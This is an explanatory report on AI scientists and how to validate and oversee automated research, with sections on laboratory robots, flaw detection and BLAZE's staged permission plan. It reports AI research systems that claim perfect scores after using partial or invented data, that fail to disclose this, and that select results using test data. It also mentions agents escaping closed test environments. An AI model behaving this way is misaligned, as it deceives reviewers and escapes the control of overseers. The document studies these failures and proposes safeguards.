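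General-purpose robots might remove that last requirement by using equipment designed for people. The chief executive of Medra, a robotics company, says its systems can operate more than 75% of the instruments that scientists already use. But a single experiment may need several instruments. If it needed five, and the robot had an independent 75% chance of being able to operate each, it would have only a 24% chance of being able to operate all five. Experiments also include work between instruments, such as dissecting tissue or noticing that cells look unhealthy.

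Automation may also change which experiments scientists attempt. If robots can make a million identical measurements cheaply, a funder may prefer to pay for those rather than for a project that depends on a new manual technique. Robots would then do a growing share of all experiments without becoming able to do any of the rare ones.

Ginkgo's price quotes could help test the argument. A record of which protocols its robots could not run, and of how often different laboratories asked for the same protocol, would show how much bench work is too rare to automate.

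## How much validation and oversight each stage needs

Whether a claim is true and whether an action is safe are separate questions, and a check for one may not cover the other. A robot that adds a drug to liver cells may harm nobody and still give a wrong result. A system that reads papers may describe, accurately and with good citations, how to make a virus more dangerous.

### Flaws that a finished paper can hide

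Peer reviewers mostly judge the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether that is enough when an AI scientist did the research. They gave two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, an invented task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The task was new, so the models could not have memorised the answers in training. The researchers then looked for four flaws.

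One problem was choosing easy datasets. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. When The AI Scientist could see the best earlier score on each dataset, the easiest group made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

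Luo and colleagues also tested for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training. They gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system leaked test data into its training. But The AI Scientist reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs, after using only part of the data or making up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention that it had done so.

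To test whether the systems misused metrics, the researchers offered them two equally suitable scores and arranged the data so that one came out lower. They found no sign that either system favoured the more flattering score, but the choices were arbitrary. In all 20 runs in which the instructions listed one particular score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score.

The most serious flaw was selective reporting. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and pick one to build on or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment that did worst in development had the best test score. This should not affect the choice, because researchers are supposed to keep test data for a single final check. The AI Scientist never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.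 For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%. A reader of the resulting paper would see one good score and could not tell that the system had used the test data to select it.

Finally, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each flaw in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer. Guessing would score 50%.

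| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model did no better than chance when given only the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for any research an AI system carried out autonomously.

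Even with logs and code, the model would be too inaccurate to rely on alone. It flagged 78% of the flawed projects but also 30% of the sound ones. If 100 papers in 1,000 were flawed, it would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would be flawed. It could still work as a screen, like the one for drug hypotheses earlier, because human experts would have to examine only 348 papers instead of 1,000, although the screen would miss 22 flawed ones.

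The experiment is weaker evidence about human reviewers, because none took part, and an expert might notice more in a paper than this model did. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. These planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

The recommendation also suits some stages better than others. For an experiment on a computer, the logs and code can record nearly everything, and another researcher can rerun the code. A laboratory robot's log might record that the robot took liquid from tube 4, but not that tube 4 held the wrong drug. For work with documents, a log can show which papers the system opened, but it can't show negative results that nobody published.

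### Discovering the rules of an invented world

A system that reports honestly may still be unable to discover anything. A common objection to AI scientists is that language models only recombine what they saw in training. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tested this objection at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research.

An agent called Albert investigated five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and three to six simulated instruments that Albert could use. Albert proposed several hypotheses, chose one, tested it with an experiment, and repeated the cycle for up to 24 hours, until it submitted a theory. Language models counted the correct rules in the theory, and people checked many of the results.

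In the chemistry world, Albert found all five rules when it ran on GPT-5.5 but only two when it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In each of the other worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either model, and there were some rules that no model found.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, since the models worked out rules they could not have looked up. It is weaker evidence about real science, because Albert knew that each world had rules to find, could measure every part of it, and used simulated instruments. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that worlds designed with a model's help might suit the models. They conclude that leading models are worth testing seriously on research problems, but evaluators need to be more careful.

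One reason for care is that Albert lost no marks for false rules, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones would score the same as a theory with only the three true ones. The published scores also come from the best of three runs. A scientist in a real laboratory would not know which run was best or which rules were false, and would have to test them all.

In a second set of trials, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients, with a charge for each experiment after the first 15. Letting Albert write its own code or keep advice from earlier runs did not reliably improve its score. When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The extra experiments use few resources on a computer, but in a laboratory they could use up a month's supplies, so people would need to set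 a spending limit beforehand.

The researchers also found that some agents read the records of earlier runs when they had access to them. The researchers did not consider this cheating, because old records are useful evidence for solving a problem. But it spoiled the comparison between runs, so they isolated the runs from one another.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

A paper can overstate a result that passed its test. For several types of system, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists a claim that the usual evidence supports and a stronger claim that it doesn't. For example, success in laboratory tests doesn't make a proposed drug a proven therapy, and making a target material doesn't show that it is new.

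Software can enforce part of this discipline. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* describes BLAZE, a research system with a writing tool that grades the evidence for each sentence. The grades include "unverified", "pilot" and "replicated", and lower grades permit only weaker wording. In one example, a draft said that a method for detecting failed simulations of ice shelves "demonstrates superior performance". The evidence came from 36 runs at one setting, so the tool limited the sentence to that setting and added that further checks were pending.

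This addresses overstatement, but it can't correct evidence that is wrong. The tool's checks are also part of the system that did the research, so they are less independent than an outside reviewer's. BLAZE's developers leave the final claims to people.

### BLAZE's four steps towards the laboratory

BLAZE now works only with documents and computers. To address the safety question, its developers propose extending its permissions in four steps, D0 to D3.

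| Step | What the system may do | Evidence required | What people decide | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Review literature, write and run code, simulate, help with writing and reviewing | Traceable sources, code, data, settings, results and review records | Scope, claims, use of resources, authorship and release | A failed validation, or a breach of permissions or resource limits |
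| D1 | Check laboratory protocols without operating any equipment | The D0 records, expert review, a hazard analysis, and an offline test that can reject the protocol | Whether to approve the protocol and move towards a physical experiment | An unresolved hazard, a test that measures the wrong thing, or instructions that don't fit the instrument |
| D2 | Operate approved tools under supervision and within fixed limits | A validated D1 protocol, calibration, tests of safety interlocks, a way to detect anomalies, and caps on resources | Whether to approve each run and its limits, and when to stop or restart | An anomaly, a breach of any limit, or a missing human confirmation |
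| D3 | Adapt its own low-risk experiments within limits that people approved beforehand | Repeated D2 results for the same instrument and type of hazard, plus an independent safety review | The limits, any exceptions, and when to stop or restart | A breach of the limits, instrument drift, a safety alarm, or unfamiliar conditions |

(An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action, for example by keeping a robot arm still while its door is open.)

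The main difference between D2 and D3 is that people approve every run at D2, while at D3 they approve a range of conditions and the system chooses runs within it. GPT-5 chose protein mixtures in much this way, within limits that people at Ginkgo had set.

Permission at one step does not carry over to the next step, to another instrument or to another type of hazard. Under the plan, an agent that has safely used a pipetting robot to test vorinostat on cultured liver cells would still need separate permission to operate a centrifuge, or to use the same robot on cells infected with a hepatitis virus.

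It takes about 300 safe runs in a row to rule out a 1% accident rate per run with 95% confidence, because a system with that rate would still complete 300 runs without an accident about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Even then, those runs provide little evidence about a hazard that was absent from all of them.

Under this rule, a laboratory that performs a procedure every day could collect enough evidence within a year, but one that needs it only three times never could and would need a person to approve every run. The experiments that are too rare to repay the cost of a robot would therefore also be the hardest to clear for autonomous work.

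BLAZE's developers want the equipment's own control software to enforce the limits, where the agent can't change them. This seems wise because, in ARIA's case, agents used whatever files they could open. But only D0 exists so far. The other three steps are proposals, and nobody has tested whether they would prevent accidents.

### Risks that need no robot

BLAZE's developers see some risk even in D0. Code can damage other systems, large computations can waste money, and work on sensitive data or dangerous subjects needs controls even if nothing physical happens.

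Some of the danger comes from the information itself. A system that searches the literature could assemble a method for making a pathogen more harmful, and nobody can recall the text once it has spread. Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory-AI company LabOS, argues in the biotechnology magazine GEN that the immediate risk is low because a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice to make and release a virus. That is a real barrier, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial found such work difficult even with AI advice. But it offers little protection if the person asking for the information already has the skills and intends to use them.

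Using sensitive data is a more ordinary risk. A system looking for liver drugs might analyse the hospital records of patients who gave permission for a different study. Removing their names does not eliminate the risk. In *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research*, Rai reports the World Health Organization's warning that AI can find patterns and make predictions that nobody anticipated when the data was collected. For example, a model might infer from liver tests and prescriptions that a patient drinks heavily.

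In 2026, AI agents under test also broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them and reached outside systems. Cong concludes that people must set firm limits on what an AI can do and where it can get information. He suggests adding a sentence to its instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is useful for telling the AI what people want, but it works only if the AI follows it. Blocking network access or keeping patient records on a separate machine doesn't depend on the AI following instructions.

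### Guidance on health research

Health research already has a system for overseeing studies that involve people. Before a study begins, researchers usually submit their plan to a research ethics committee, which can require changes or refuse approval. In September 2026, the World Health Organization published *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, a report on whether this system can cope with AI.

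The report distinguishes research that uses AI to analyse health data, research that uses AI tools for other tasks, and research on the AI tools themselves. These categories don't correspond to the three stages. For example, Co-Scientist's search for liver drugs would fall into the second category, and a trial of whether Co-Scientist helps doctors would fall into the third.

WHO considers the way ethics committees operate unfit for this work. Committees examine research too early, they may not coordinate well when a study spans several countries, and private companies may never submit their research to them. The timing is a particular problem for closed loops, because a committee can approve the first experiment, but the system chooses later ones from results that did not exist when the committee met. Approving a range of permitted experiments, as in D3, would suit such a system better than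 approving a fixed plan.

According to Rai, some studies also escape ethics review because they use anonymised data or involve no direct contact with people. The report therefore looks beyond committees to funders, journals, regulators and the bodies that control access to data. The considerations it offers these groups are not legally binding, and they cover only health. A materials laboratory like A-Lab has no patients whose involvement would bring its work before an ethics committee.

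In *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Eren and Perez (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory propose that independent bodies review autonomous experiments in each field, much as ethics and biosafety committees review research now. The reviewers would examine how people can intervene, who has access to the data, whether the work could serve harmful purposes, and how consistently the model reasons. They would approve a system only if people could override it, testers had deliberately tried to make it fail, and its developers introduced it gradually and kept full records.

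Cong told GEN that it is still unclear how companies applying to regulators should record and report AI's part in their experiments.

### Should oversight rise with physical reach?

BLAZE's developers believe that human authority matters more as a system moves from computers into the laboratory. The best argument for their view is that physical actions, such as mixing chemicals, are harder to undo than mistakes on a computer, where a researcher can delete a faulty simulation and restore the files from a backup. Instruments also drift, some materials are dangerous, and people may be working nearby. Even harmless mistakes use up supplies, as happened with the incompatible chemicals at Molecule.one.

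A rule based on physical reach is also easy to apply, because an inspector can see whether a system controls a robot and the developer can't easily dispute this. People already have to connect the instruments and stock the laboratory, and they can ask then whether the experiment should go ahead.

A rule based only on physical reach fails when a physical task is harmless or a digital one is dangerous. The robot that mixed dyes could do little harm beyond spilling them. An agent with patient records and an internet connection can cause serious harm without any physical action, yet the rule would require closer oversight of the robot.

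### Oversight that follows the hazard

The alternative is to set oversight according to how much harm a task could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how easily people could check the result, regardless of the stage. Under this rule, the dye-mixing robot could run all night unsupervised, while a computer search for new toxins would need approval before it started. Permissions could also differ within one project. A system might be allowed to rerun its analysis of liver cells without limit but need a person's consent to send the results to another laboratory.

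This view fits the purpose of oversight better, and BLAZE's plan partly adopts it. BLAZE's developers advise first automating reversible tasks that produce evidence, and D3 depends on the type of hazard as well as the instrument. For judging whether results are true, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* likewise puts more weight on whether the evaluator is reliable and independent than on how automated the system is. By that standard, a proof checker deserves more trust than a robot whose own software decides whether it succeeded.

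Its weakness is that somebody has to recognise the hazard beforehand. Nobody at Molecule.one foresaw that the chemicals were incompatible, and failing to foresee an explosive mixture could kill someone. Developers also have an incentive to rate their own systems as low-risk, and that rating is harder to verify than whether a system uses a robot.

The two approaches work better together: physical reach can set the starting level of oversight, and evidence about the particular task can then raise or lower it. Lowering it should take more evidence than raising it, because the permanent damage that may follow a missing approval is worse than the hour lost to an unnecessary one.

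### People as the final judges

A third view is that people should make the final decision at every stage. Eren and Perez argue that, for now, AI should add to human judgement, not replace it, in validating results, reviewing papers and deciding ethical questions. They cite models that become unreliable as problems grow more complex. Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI* describes a health policy paper that gives similar advice. Under that advice, people would frame the questions, judge the quality of the evidence, interpret it in context and verify what automated searches retrieve. This oversight matters most for work with documents, because no program can confirm the conclusion, even though a reader can check the citations.

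The best argument for this position is that a person has to be responsible for decisions such as giving patients a drug. A proof checker can confirm a proof, but it can't take that responsibility. Someone also has to decide whether a correct answer is worth having. The BLAZE paper notes that automation makes research papers easier to produce without making it easier to judge whether a question matters.

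Human approval can become a formality when there is too much to approve, because reviewers are likely to stop paying attention. Molecule.one's project with OpenAI ran 10,080 reactions. A chemist who spent one minute on each would have needed 168 hours, more than four working weeks.

People can keep the final judgement without approving every action if they decide the goal, the limits and which claims to publish. Cong compares this to a self-driving car, where the person sets the destination and the car drives. He has a company to promote, but he is cautious about the technology and opposes fully self-driving laboratories. His comparison works for routine runs but fails when nobody can tell whether the goal has been reached, as often happens when a result is unexpected.

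AI might help people judge research, or it might mislead them. BLAZE's developers have designed a trial in which 50 students would review research papers, then revise their reviews either with AI feedback or alone. The trial would measure whether the feedback helps students find serious flaws and whether it leads them to drop correct criticisms. The second outcome matters because a reviewer who defers to the AI provides no independent check. When the developers described the trial in 2026, it had no ethics approval and no participants. Even if it goes ahead, a trial of 50 students from one laboratory could give only a rough answer.

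### Where people should decide

The table applies these arguments to each stage. It divides in-silico research in two because a proof checker is much more reliable than the checks on other computer work. The decision points are judgements based on the cases above, because no experiment has compared different arrangements.

| Stage | Typical error | Available check | Cost of a missed error | Suitable human decision point |
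|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-bound | Missing or misreading a study, or presenting an old idea as new | Tracing each claim to its source; testing the hypothesis requires an experiment | Wasted laboratory time, or dangerous information that nobody can recall | Before starting on a hazardous subject, and before testing or publishing a proposal |
| In-silico: formal proofs | Proving a statement that differs from the original question | A proof checker for the proof, and a mathematician for the statement | A false claim to have solved the problem, which others can usually correct | When accepting the formal statement |
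| In-silico: data, machine learning and simulation | Selective reporting, unsuitable data or an inaccurate simulator | Logs and code, fresh data, and a physical test where one is possible | Later research built on a false result, a leak of private data, or damage to outside systems | Before granting access to data or networks, and before publishing |
| Physical | Misidentifying a product, mislabelling a sample or combining incompatible ingredients | Samples with known answers, a different instrument, or repetition by hand | Lost materials and months of work, broken equipment, injury or a harmful release | Before the first run, after any anomaly, and whenever the instrument or hazard changes |
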